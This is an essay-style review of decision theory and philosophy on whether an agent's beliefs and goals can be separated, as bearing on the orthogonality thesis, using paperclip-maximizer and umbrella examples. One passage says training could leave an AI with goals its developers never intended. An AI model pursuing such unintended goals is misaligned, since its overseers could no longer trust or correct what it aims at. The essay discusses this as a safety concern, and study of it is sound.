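Taylor doubts that human brains contain a separate store of values. Even the parts that seem to hold values may work more like Q-learning, in which a system learns a single score for each action in each situation. The score estimates how much reward will follow, so it mixes what the action will cause with how good that would be. In the two-factory example, a machine that had learned this way might store just 64 for the coast and 50 for inland, with no separate record of the odds on the port or the worth of a paperclip. After the dockers' vote, it couldn't recalculate the coast's score from the new odds, and might have to correct it by building there a few times and getting less reward than predicted.

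Language further mixes goals and beliefs, because people develop some of their values by talking and reasoning. Taylor cites the philosopher Peter Singer as someone whose reflection on morality can change how people act. People can also change their minds about which of their goals are final without behaving very differently. Someone might first say they help others in order to be happy, and later say they look after themselves in order to help others.

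*On Goal-Models*, an essay by AI researcher Richard Ngo featured on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), draws on predictive processing, a theory of the brain that treats beliefs and goals as the same kind of thing. In this theory, both are models that generate predictions, but beliefs mainly predict what we will observe and goals mainly "predict" what we will do. This would explain why the two are hard to tell apart, though a brain could still have separate models for each.

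Taylor infers that if the orthogonality thesis is true, humans have no identifiable values that belong on its goal axis. This would be a problem for any project to give an AI "human values", because there may be no fixed set of them to copy. It has much less bearing on whether the thesis is true. Taylor grants that orthogonality could still apply to superintelligences, and a designer could keep goals and beliefs separate even if evolution did not. The mixing of goals and beliefs in humans is relevant to a paperclip maximizer only if the process that produces it resembles the one that produced us.

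### Goals that observers ascribe and goals that agents represent

*Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals*, a 2026 post written in the AI alignment research programme MATS with Ngo as mentor, argues that processes such as evolution and AI training connect goals to beliefs. The post first distinguishes two meanings of "goal". A revealed goal is one that an observer ascribes to something because of what it reliably preserves or spreads. In this sense, a parent has the goal of spreading genes, and even a growing ice crystal has a goal. An internal goal is one that an agent represents in its own world model, such as getting a nice job.

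*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes another way for an observer to ascribe a goal. A mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese if we can predict its turns well by assuming it is trying to get there, whether or not it has any idea of cheese. The mouse is least goal-directed when it turns at random and most goal-directed when it always makes the uniquely best choice.

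An internal goal requires a concept of the thing wanted. A worm with 302 neurons avoids places that are too hot or cold, but it can't want a job, because it has no concept of one. The post concludes that the orthogonality thesis is therefore "stone-dead" for internal goals. Greater intelligence wouldn't completely solve the problem, because an agent is always smaller than its world, so some concepts will be too large for its model.

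A commenter replied that the strong form of the thesis already allows for the worm. If the difficulty of representing a goal counts toward whether the goal is tractable, then a goal too complex for the worm is not a counterexample. Bostrom and Armstrong also made exceptions for goals too large for an agent to hold. The worm example refutes only the crude claim that every mind, however simple, can have every goal. This limit doesn't rule out a paperclip goal in a dangerous machine, because any machine intelligent enough to worry about could easily represent a paperclip.

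Another commenter pointed out to Taylor that people often want things they have no idea how to get. Taylor agreed that an agent's goals are limited by what it can understand rather than what it can achieve, and gave the example of animals that can't do mathematics and so can't care about its beauty as mathematicians do.

The post claims that selection shapes goals and beliefs together. Animals want food, sex and safety, and have the concepts they need to pursue them, but they don't represent the goal of spreading their genes. The post infers that an animal's world model exists partly to represent goals that serve its genes. Intelligence and goals would then depend on each other, since intelligence consists largely of having a good world model.

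Psychology gives this view some support. *Toward a Cognitive Science of Beliefs* discusses findings and evolutionary considerations that seem to imply that the mind is designed to form useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. Which beliefs are useful depends on an animal's goals, so two species could have very different pictures of the same forest. However, false beliefs become more harmful when an agent makes complicated plans. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is for people to have jobs might pay attention to different things, but both would do worse if they were wrong about when a port they rely on will close.

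The post's argument is about which agents are likely to arise, so it does not contradict weak orthogonality. It would count against the strong form only if selection favoured some goals because other goals were inherently harder to combine with intelligence, and not merely because those goals had been less useful to ancestors or trainers.

The post is optimistic about AI because training should rule out many combinations of goals and beliefs that are possible in principle. But a narrower range of goals isn't necessarily safer. In the post's example, evolution selected animals for spreading their genes and produced animals that want other things. Training could likewise select an AI for pleasing its developers and leave it with goals they never intended.

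## Whether an agent's choices reveal separate beliefs and goals

An observer who can't look inside an agent has to infer its beliefs and goals from what it does. Taylor argues that many combinations of beliefs and goals will fit the same behavior, because a change in the probabilities can cancel a change in the utilities.

Suppose that an agent gives rain a probability of 1/2 and has these utilities:

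| | Rain | Dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 8 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the agent takes it. If we double the weight of rain and halve both utilities in the rain column, the weights become 1 for rain and 1/2 for dry weather. Dividing by their total, 3/2, gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 4 = 10/3, and leaving it has 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 8 = 8/3, so the agent still takes it.

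The same thing works with any positive multiplier m(w) for each world:

P′(w) = m(w) × P(w) / Z and U′(o, w) = U(o) / m(w), where Z = Σ m(w) × P(w).

The multipliers cancel when we multiply P′ by U′, so every action's expected utility is its old value divided by Z. In the example Z is 3/2, which turns 5 and 4 into 10/3 and 8/3. We can't tell from the agent's choices alone whether it thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, or thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather but cares half as much about what happens if it rains.

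Taylor adds that we could describe all agents as wanting to maximize the same quantity and differing only in their beliefs about what produces it. Yudkowsky's story about aliens who pay for paperclips similarly replaces a strange desire for paperclips with a strange belief about who will reward us for them. Taylor uses this duality to argue against strong orthogonality. An agent's beliefs clearly depend on its intelligence, so if beliefs and utilities are interchangeable, its utilities probably depend on its intelligence too. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from money pumps.

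### Utilities that depend on the world

The new utilities depend on the world as well as the outcome. The umbrella example doesn't show this clearly, because each outcome occurs in only one kind of weather. But the paperclip machine's inland factory makes 50 million paperclips whether or not the port stays open. Doubling the weight of an open port raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.75, and those 50 million paperclips are then worth 25 points if the port is open and 50 if it is closed. The coast scores 40 and inland 31.25, so the machine still builds on the coast. However, it now has a peculiar goal, in which paperclips matter twice as much when the port is closed.

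Many theories exclude goals that value the same outcome differently in different worlds. If we accept this restriction, as Savage's theory does, an agent's choices among all possible bets uniquely determine its probabilities. However, Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, quotes the economist Edi Karni's objection that giving an outcome the same utility in every world is only a convention, with no implications for what anyone chooses.

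Baccelli illustrates the problem with an example based on work by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. In a version with familiar currencies, a euro will be worth either one dollar or two tomorrow, and someone is indifferent between getting $100 if the euro is worth one dollar and getting $100 if it is worth two. If we assume that a dollar is equally valuable to them either way, they must think the two exchange rates equally likely. But they will also be indifferent between getting €200 at the first rate and €100 at the second, since each is worth $200. If we assume instead that a euro is equally valuable to them either way, and that twice as many euros are twice as good, they must think the second rate twice as likely. Both combinations of beliefs and values fit all of this person's choices.

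The problem can also arise when someone cares about the event itself. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she gives his recovery a probability of 0.9. If an extra dollar is worth three times as much to her when he recovers and can enjoy it with her, the probability is 0.75. Either description predicts which insurance she will buy, but Tsakas notes that we need her actual belief to predict other things, such as whether she will book a holiday for next summer. Savage knew about the problem and wrote that he was willing to live with it "until something better comes along".

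### Whether more evidence helps

Watching the two umbrella agents learn doesn't help us tell them apart. Suppose both think a barometer falls with probability 0.8 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it isn't. When it falls, the first agent's probability of rain rises from 1/2 to 0.8 and the second's from 2/3 to 8/9, and both take the umbrella. When it stays steady, their probabilities fall to 0.2 and 1/3, and both leave the umbrella at home. Conditionalization removes some worlds and rescales the rest equally, so it leaves the multipliers unchanged. If the agents learn for certain that it is raining, they agree about the weather, and the second agent's halved utilities don't affect its choice.

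The two agents do disagree about the barometer. The first expects it to fall half of the time, and the second 60% of the time. If we know that it falls half of the time and assume that the agent knows this too, only the first description fits.

Tsakas uses this kind of assumption to find out what the wife believes. Her husband joins a drug trial in which half of the patients get the drug and half get a placebo. Suppose she thinks the probability that he got the drug is 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he stays paralysed. We can learn these two numbers from bets, because once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which pill he took. The numbers fit the known 50% chance of getting the drug only if she gives his recovery a probability of 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. Her probability that he got the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing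 this by the 0.5 chance of the placebo gives 0.1, her probability that he will recover without the drug. Lu (2019) shows in *Bayesian Identification* that an observer can also infer beliefs and world-dependent utilities from repeated choices made with two different amounts of information. As Tsakas notes, this method needs a lot of data and won't work for a single event, such as one man's recovery.

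Another way to separate the descriptions is to let the agent influence the weather, an idea that goes back to the economist Jacques Drèze. Suppose that both umbrella agents have already taken their umbrellas, and that pressing a button would lower the first agent's probability of rain from 1/2 to 1/4 and the second's from 2/3 to 2/5. The first agent won't press the button, because it likes having its umbrella in the rain (6) more than in dry weather (4). The second agent will, because its utilities are 3 in the rain and 4 in dry weather. Baccelli proves that if an agent has enough influence of this kind, only one combination of probabilities and utilities fits its choices. The proof assumes that exerting the influence doesn't itself make the agent worse off, and that the agent's utilities don't also vary with what it does.

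Baccelli argues that separate beliefs and goals are harder to infer from the choices of agents that maximize expected utility than from those of some agents that don't. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen finds that an observer can often uniquely identify the beliefs and utilities of such non-maximizing agents.

### The Jeffrey-Bolker theory

A theory that treats actions as events like any others still leaves some ambiguity. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey assigned both a probability and a desirability to every event, including "it rains" and "I take the umbrella". The desirability V of an event is how good the agent expects things to be if the event happens. In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, Bolker (1967) gave theorems on when such numbers exist for an agent's preferences and how far the preferences determine them.

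Abram Demski explains the result with a diagram in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, crediting the idea to Scott Garrabrant. Each event is an arrow that goes P units to the right and P × V units up, so its slope is V, and the agent prefers events with steeper arrows. If two events can't both happen, adding their arrows gives the arrow for "one or the other". We can stretch, slant or rotate the whole diagram without changing which arrows are steeper, as long as we don't flip it over and every arrow still points to the right. The agent's preferences therefore fit not only P and V but also

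P′ = P × (cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d),

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, which keeps the ranking the same. Second, cV + d must be positive for every event with a probability above zero, so that no probability becomes negative. Third, cV + d must equal 1 for the event that is certain to happen, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. If c is 0, the formulas only rescale desirability, but any other value of c changes the probabilities too.

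For example, let a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1, and suppose that exactly one of two events will happen:

| | P | V | cV + d | P′ | V′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good event | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Bad event | 1/2 | −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −2 |
| One or the other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ranking is the same before and after, so the agent's preferences don't determine whether it thinks the two events are equally likely or the good one is three times as likely as the other.

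The Jeffrey-Bolker formulas use Taylor's method but tie the multiplier to desirability, so they never reverse a preference. Taylor's change can. The first umbrella agent would rather learn that it has an umbrella and it is raining (6) than that it has an umbrella and it is dry (4), but Taylor's change reverses this preference by turning the values into 3 and 4. An agent may have no way to act on such a preference, though, since it usually can't choose the weather. Demski considers it a drawback that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory needs preferences between any two events.

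The new probabilities can be odd. One commenter notes that someone who values an amount of money M in proportion to its size will act like someone who values it at M/(1 + M) and multiplies its probability by 1 + M. The second person gets less and less from each extra dollar but is more optimistic about getting rich. If we redescribe the paperclip machine this way, counting in millions of paperclips, the coast scores about 0.985 and inland about 0.980, so it still builds on the coast. But its probability that the port will stay open is now 0.93 if it builds on the coast and 0.6 if it builds inland, as though its choice of site were evidence about the dockers. Savage's theory excludes this, because the probabilities of its worlds don't depend on the agent's action. Demski grants that axioms like Savage's make the rotation impossible, but calls using them "cheating to rule it out".

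If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, any c other than 0 makes some probability negative, so the agent's preferences determine its probabilities uniquely. That doesn't help with the paperclip machine, because the number of paperclips can't fall below zero. A positive c is therefore possible even if there is no limit to how many paperclips the machine could make. A discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions another remedy, which is to start with the agent's own judgments about which events are more probable. This works because it assumes that the agent has beliefs apart from its preferences.

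### Agents that make mistakes

So far we have assumed the observer knows that the agent chooses well by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They represent an agent as a reward function R, which specifies what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's biases and errors. Even an observer who knows the whole policy can't rule out any reward function from it, because for each one some planner produces that policy.

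Suppose that a machine makes as many paperclips as it can. We could describe it in any of these ways:

- It wants paperclips and plans perfectly.
- It hates paperclips and always chooses the worst plan by its own standards.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- It wants only to do exactly what it does at each moment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the first description, though most people would choose it because it seems simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as AIXI does. The second description is barely longer than the first, because it only adds a minus sign to both the planner and the reward. The last two are little longer than the policy itself, and no description can be much shorter than the policy, because every description has to generate it.

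"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues, without proving it, that a sensible description of a human's goals and reasoning is probably longer than the degenerate ones. The sensible description would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. The argument may not apply to an ideal paperclip maximizer, whose shortest description could well be "make as many paperclips as possible". But a description that reverses both the machine's goal and the way it pursues that goal would be about as short, so simplicity couldn't tell us whether the machine's goal is to make paperclips or to avoid making them.

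People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that we must share assumptions we didn't learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that people don't usually do the opposite of what would help them.

### Looking inside

None of these results shows that an agent's beliefs and goals are mixed together inside it. The first umbrella agent could be a program that stores its probabilities, 1/2 and 1/2, in one file and its utilities, 6, 4, 0 and 8, in another. Its twin would store probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and utilities of 3, 4, 0 and 8. Their choices match however the barometer moves, but anyone who opens the files can see the difference. We can also make them behave differently by writing 1/2 and 1/2 in both probability files. The first agent still takes its umbrella, but the twin leaves its umbrella at home, because its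 expected utility is now 3.5 for taking it and 4 for leaving it. Some experiments on trained AI systems similarly change a model's beliefs in order to measure its goals.

A third program might store only the products of probability and utility. For taking the umbrella, these are 3 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, and for leaving it, 0 and 4. When the barometer falls, the program multiplies the rain numbers by 0.8 and the dry numbers by 0.2, then adds them to get 2.8 for taking the umbrella and 0.8 for leaving it. It will always choose as the other two do, but it has no separate record of how likely rain is or how bad it is to get wet. An agent whose beliefs and goals are completely separate can therefore behave the same way as one with no such separation, so the behaviour is not evidence for either.

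Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which an agent's internal workings reveal its goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the tens. If her program estimates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants to flatter him. But this inference works only if the variable that seems to stand for her chance of winning really does. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that it would be harder to establish what the "symbols" in a human brain stand for.

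Someone could object that beliefs and utilities are only tools for describing behaviour, so the files don't settle what the agent "really" believes. Tsakas assumes that people have actual beliefs, but acknowledges an older tradition in which a belief has meaning only as part of a model of someone's choices. On that view, there may be no fact about which umbrella agent is which. Taylor's argument against strong orthogonality still wouldn't follow, because an agent may have several equally good descriptions without its goals changing in any of them as it becomes better informed. In both descriptions of the umbrella agent, the utilities stay the same while it learns about the weather.

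Taylor expects this kind of reply, that an agent's goals and starting probabilities could both stay fixed while its other beliefs change, but doubts that a realistic agent can be separated so neatly into these parts. That doubt depends on how agents with limited computing power reason, which the umbrella example leaves out.

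## Whether learning facts changes what an agent wants

Suppose a machine's final goal is to follow the instruction in a sealed envelope. It knows the instruction is to make either paperclips or staples, and it gives paperclips a probability of 0.7. Following the instruction is worth 10 points and doing anything else is worth nothing. Making paperclips therefore has an expected utility of 7, compared with 3 for making staples, so the machine makes paperclips.

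Then the machine notices that someone has stapled the envelope shut. It thinks a person ordering staples would do this with probability 0.8, and a person ordering paperclips with probability 0.2. Conditionalization gives weights of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for paperclips and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for staples, which normalize to about 0.37 and 0.63. The machine switches to making staples. Later it opens the envelope and finds that the instruction is to make staples.

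| | Probability that the instruction is "paperclips" | Expected utility of making paperclips | Expected utility of making staples | Utility of following the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| After noticing the staple | 0.37 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 10 |
| After opening the envelope | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The machine's final goal, shown in the last column, never changes, because conditionalization changes only the probabilities. Someone watching the factory might still think that the machine used to want paperclips and now wants staples.

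We could have told this machine apart from a true paperclip maximizer before anything changed. The envelope machine would have given up as many as 3 points of utility to read the instruction, since reading it would raise its expected utility from 7 to 10. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake would give up nothing, because the instruction makes no difference to how many paperclips it can make. Häggström relied on the same distinction when he told Lindenfors that a machine willing to give up making paperclips for something worthier never simply wanted paperclips.

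### Why an agent would check the colour of the sky

Arbital argues that an agent has a reason to let evidence change its beliefs but no matching reason to let evidence change its goal. This answers the objection that beliefs can seem to resist change as well as goals do. Someone who thinks the sky is green won't want to start thinking it is blue, because they expect that they would then be wrong. If a similar argument shows that a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal, it seems to show that any silly belief is equally safe from change.

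Suppose the paperclip machine runs on solar panels, which it has to tune to either green or blue light. With the right panels it will make 100 tons of paperclips, and with the wrong ones it will make none. It is 90% sure the sky is green. If it buys green panels without checking, it can expect 90 tons. If it first checks an accurate sensor, it can expect 100 tons. So it would give up almost 10 tons of paperclips to check the sensor, even though it expects the reading to confirm what it already thinks.

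Now suppose the agent considers using the sensor to choose its goal, so that it will want staples if the sky is blue. It would still make 100 tons of paperclips under a green sky but none under a blue one, so its expected paperclip output would fall from 100 tons to 90. That loss equals the 10 tons it gains by using the sensor to choose its panels.

The argument requires the machine to have some doubt about the color of the sky. If it were certain that the sky was green, it would expect to learn nothing from the sensor and wouldn't pay for it. Arbital accepts that all starting probabilities are, by default, equally stable under reflection. An agent that learns from a sensor doesn't have to change its starting probabilities, because they already include what it will conclude from each possible reading. In that respect they are like a final goal, and the agent has a reason to revise only its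 current opinions.

### Agents that start with different beliefs

Starting probabilities also differ from goals in that enough evidence can make them irrelevant. Suppose Ann thinks a coin has a 0.9 probability of being fair and a 0.1 probability of being weighted to land heads three times in four. Bob gives 0.1 to fair and 0.9 to weighted. Ann's probability that the next toss will be heads is 0.525, and Bob's is 0.725. They then see 30 heads in 40 tosses. This result is about 187 times as likely with the weighted coin as with the fair one, so Ann's probability of heads rises to about 0.74 and Bob's to about 0.75.

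The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962 (explained in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*). Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities for all the infinite sequences of observations they might make. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event that has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. If this holds and both agents conditionalize on the same data forever, then with probability 1 according to Q, the biggest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks towards zero. For this to happen with probability 1 according to both agents, P must also be absolutely continuous with respect to Q. Together, the two conditions mean that the agents agree on which events are possible (Miller and Sanchirico 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*).

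Carl, who is certain the coin is fair, shows why the condition matters. Everything Ann considers impossible, Carl also considers impossible, so he can be sure that her forecasts will approach his. Ann can't be sure that his will approach hers. If the coin keeps landing heads three times in four, her probability of heads will approach 0.75 while Carl's stays at 0.5.

The theorem gives some support to the view that beliefs converge as agents learn more, but it doesn't include a utility function, so it doesn't show that their goals converge too. If the paperclip machine and the machine that wants people to have jobs studied the same shipping records for a thousand years, they might agree almost exactly about the odds of a strike and still build their factories in different places.

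Real agents with different goals may not reach that agreement, because they will study different records, one looking at steel prices and the other at unemployment figures. The theorem also assumes that both agents use the same list of possible observations, and it puts no limit on how long agreement will take. It covers only what they will observe, so agents who agree on every forecast could still disagree forever about a question that no observation bears on.

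### Lewis on desires and beliefs about the good

So far, we have assumed that beliefs and desires are separate. If wanting something were the same as believing it to be good, learning could change what an agent wants for its own sake. David Lewis discusses this idea in *Desire as belief* (1988), which begins with an example in which your philosophy department has to hire either Neiss or Meane. Neiss is an old friend of yours who is friendly, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but is a slightly better philosopher. You vote for Meane because you believe hiring Meane would be good. It looks as if a belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that you also wanted to hire the best candidate, but this was a "cold" desire, without the enthusiasm you feel about having Neiss as a colleague.

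Lewis then tries to show that desires can't match beliefs about goodness in the most straightforward way. Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and let A° (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that it would be good for Meane to get it. V(A) is how much you want A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis that Lewis calls Desire as Belief is that a rational agent always has

V(A) = P(A°),

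whatever A is. Lewis gave a simple argument against it in *Desire as belief II* (1996):

1. The equation has to hold after you learn things as well as before. When you learn A, your new V(A) must therefore be P(A° given A).
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much you value A. V(A) is already an average over the ways in which A could come true, and learning A doesn't make any of those ways more likely compared with the others.
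3. P(A° given A) must therefore equal P(A°). In other words, A and A° have to be independent.

But ordinary learning can destroy independence. Say that you begin with these probabilities:

| | Hiring Meane would be good | Hiring Meane would not be good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meane gets the job | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Meane doesn't get the job | 1/4 | 1/4 |

P(A°) and P(A° given A) are both 1/2. You then learn that either Meane gets the job or it would be good if Meane did. This rules out the bottom right cell and raises the other three to 1/3 each. P(A°) is now 2/3, but P(A° given A) is still 1/2. According to Desire as Belief, your desire for Meane to get the job should now have degree 2/3, and it should drop to 1/2 as soon as you hear that Meane has got it. This drop contradicts the second step. Anyone who wants to keep the equation has to stop conditionalizing, and Lewis thought giving up the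 equation was much more reasonable.

*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) argues that it doesn't help to require only that V(A) be close to P(A°) or proportional to it, because learning can make the difference between the two very large.

### Replies to Lewis

Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but point out that it assumes A° stays the same proposition while you learn. If what counts as good depends on your own state of mind, A° might change when your probabilities do. On one subjectivist theory, for example, "it would be good for Meane to get the job" means "I approve of Meane's getting the job". On some consequentialist theories, the right action is the one that maximizes expected goodness by the agent's own probabilities, so the meaning of "right" varies with those probabilities.

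There must also be a proposition with the right probability for A° to become. In the example, the three cells each have probability 1/3, so no combination of them adds up to 1/2. If you still value A at 1/2 after learning, you would have to divide the cells further. Hájek and Pettit recognize this problem for agents with only finitely many degrees of belief.

Lewis had anticipated the reply and thought it too easy, since nothing would make the shifting proposition a claim about what is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit answer that "an easy victory is still a victory". Their argument supports the view that beliefs can motivate, but it doesn't show that a capable mind would stop wanting paperclips. If "good" can mean something different for each agent, the paperclip machine's beliefs about what is "good" can be beliefs about what leads to more paperclips.

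Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply by separating facts from values. They treat each possible world as a pair, with all the ordinary facts in one part and all the truths about what is good in the other, and multiply the probabilities of the two parts to get the probability of the world. Learning an ordinary fact then never changes a purely evaluative belief. In the hiring example, learning that Meane got the job removes the bottom row of the table and leaves P(A°) at 1/2, as Lewis's second step requires. The problem came from learning a proposition that mixed facts with values.

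Bradley and List doubt that the second step holds if facts and values are correlated. They imagine judging athletes by a decathlon without knowing how much each event should count. If you are a good high-jumper and a poor sprinter, you will hope that the high jump counts for more. If you then learn that you will run a fast 100 metres, you may hope that sprinting does. They conclude that three claims can't all be true: that desires always equal beliefs about goodness, that learning something is true never changes how much you want it, and that whether something is true is sometimes correlated with whether it is good. Hume's followers reject the first claim, but their opponents can reject either of the others.

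The version in which facts and values are independent avoids Lewis's contradiction, but it has a serious drawback. Although the agent's final desires are beliefs about which complete outcomes are good, no ordinary fact bears on those beliefs, so no experiment or testimony can change them. A paperclip maximizer could be such an agent.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the proof is unsound because the four cells misrepresent A°. If Desire as Belief is true, Campbell argues, P(A°) must be the probability that something good happens *given* A, so conditionalizing can never make P(A°) differ from P(A° given A). Campbell admits that Lewis could reply with his own earlier result that no proposition's probability can systematically match a conditional probability in this way, but notes that philosophers dispute that result too.

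Campbell also points out a view that Lewis did not try to refute. On this view there is a single proposition G, that something objectively good happens, and every rational agent has V(A) = P(G given A). Lewis's proof doesn't rule this out, because replacing A° with G in the table removes the contradiction. Learning "A or G" raises P(G) from 1/2 to 2/3, but P(G given A) stays at 1/2, so V(A) doesn't change. Someone who thinks that every capable mind would come to share the same final goal needs a view much like this one.

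The result therefore rules out only one exact equation with a fixed meaning for "good", not motivating beliefs in general. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that both Hume's followers and his opponents should instead accept that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that Hume's opponents could also adopt a version of causal decision theory, or say that the proof applies only to impossibly idealized agents. But none of these replies gives a positive reason to think that a belief about goodness would motivate the paperclip machine.

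### Changing utilities instead of probabilities

Under the usual theory, an agent should respond to evidence by changing its beliefs (the probabilities P) and not its desires (the utilities U). In *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?* (2021), Vassend points out that the mathematics also allows an agent to change U and not P, and argues that nothing justifies updating beliefs but not desires.

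For example, when the envelope machine notices the staple, it could keep its probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3 and multiply the utilities in each possible world by the probability of finding a staple in that world. Following an instruction to make paperclips is then worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 points, and following an instruction to make staples is worth 10 × 0.8 = 8. Making paperclips has an expected utility of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and making staples has 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The ratio between them is the same as if the machine had conditionalized, so it makes the same choice.

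The two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart in people as well. In *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, moral arguments persuade a woman called Autumn to give great weight to the distant future. She thinks research on AI alignment has a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives, so she values the research at 1 billion lives. Another woman, April, reaches the same figure by changing her beliefs about the facts, and both fund the same research.

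If Vassend is right, "learning never changes an agent's utilities" is partly a convention, because learning can also be represented as a change in utilities. But a paperclip machine that updated its utilities in this way would still prefer more paperclips to fewer in every possible world that the evidence left open. It would only care more about some worlds than others. To end up preferring staples, it would have to follow a different rule, which it would expect to produce fewer paperclips.

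Recording evidence in the probabilities also has practical advantages. The online essay *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* considers an agent that represents its preferences with two probability functions instead of one probability function and a utility function. In the comments, its author suggests that such an agent would have to do twice as much updating. The author adds that if people start with similar probabilities and differ mainly in their values, someone who has learned a lot can tell the others what to believe without giving them all the evidence. Others could learn little about the envelopes from an envelope machine that kept reporting a 0.7 probability of paperclips.

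### Logical induction

Conditionalization assumes that an agent immediately sees all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Real agents have to work them out, so they can change their minds just by thinking. Taylor argues that a realistic description of this process no longer divides into beliefs that converge and goals that stay fixed. The argument uses logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

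The algorithm works like a betting market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's current probability. The traders are computer programs, and more of them join every day. A theorem prover slowly works through the consequences of some axioms and settles bets as it goes. Each day the algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, if shares in statements about distant digits of π cost 30 cents but only a tenth of those statements turn out to be true, a trader can make money by selling them until the price falls to about 10 cents.

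Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor disprove them, so the theorem prover never settles bets on them, but their prices can still move. Suppose X and Y are both undecidable, a share in X costs 60 cents and a share in Y costs 40, and the theorem prover shows that X implies Y. A trader can sell a share in X, buy a share in Y and keep the 20 cents. If X is true, then Y is too, so the share in Y covers what the trader owes on X. If X is false, the trader owes nothing. Such trades lower the price of X or raise the price of Y until X costs no more than Y. Both might end up at 40 cents, at 60 or somewhere else, depending on the details of the market.

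The probabilities of undecidable statements change as the agent thinks, but different agents needn't end up with the same ones. Taylor calls components like these probabilities oblique, and suggests adding symbols for utility to the market's language, so that the agent bets on statements about how good each outcome is. As the agent thought, its utilities would become more consistent and more plausible to it, so its goal would appear to change with intelligence. Taylor adds that researchers tried for some time, and failed, to find an ordinary Bayesian version of logical induction, in which the agent would start with a fixed prior and only conditionalize on new logical facts.

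This shows that a mind could have goals that change as it thinks, but not that every mind must. A designer could use logical induction to predict how many paperclips each plan would produce, then score the predictions with a fixed rule. The machine's estimates would change as it thought, but its preference for more paperclips would not. Taylor's argument is stronger for goals that nobody has fully specified, such as making *beautiful* paperclips, where the agent has to work out what it wants as it goes along. Even then, its opinions can't swing back and forth forever, because a trader could keep profiting by buying at the low price and selling at the high one.

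One of Taylor's commenters also objected that if a goal depends on an undecidable statement, it is hard to work out what would achieve the goal, and strong orthogonality already makes an exception for that kind of difficulty.

### Goals stored as expectations

Active inference seems to make goals even easier for evidence to change. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed the theory, which grew out of the same research as predictive processing. It represents what an agent wants as a probability distribution over what the agent "expects" to observe. A person who wants to be warm expects to feel warm, and puts on a coat to make the expectation come true. But evidence normally corrects false expectations, so the theory has to explain why a cold person doesn't just learn to expect the cold.

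Suppose that a paperclip machine of this kind expects to find its warehouse full on 90% of days. It compares its plans by how far their predicted results are from this expectation. A standard measure of the distance is

D = Σ q(o) × ln(q(o) / p(o)), summed over all observations o,

where q(o) is the probability of the observation if the machine follows the plan and p(o) is the probability in its preferred distribution. If the machine runs the factory, the warehouse will be full with probability 0.8, and D is about 0.04. If it leaves the factory idle, the probability is 0.2 and D is about 1.36. The machine runs the factory. (The full theory also favours plans that reduce the agent's uncertainty.)

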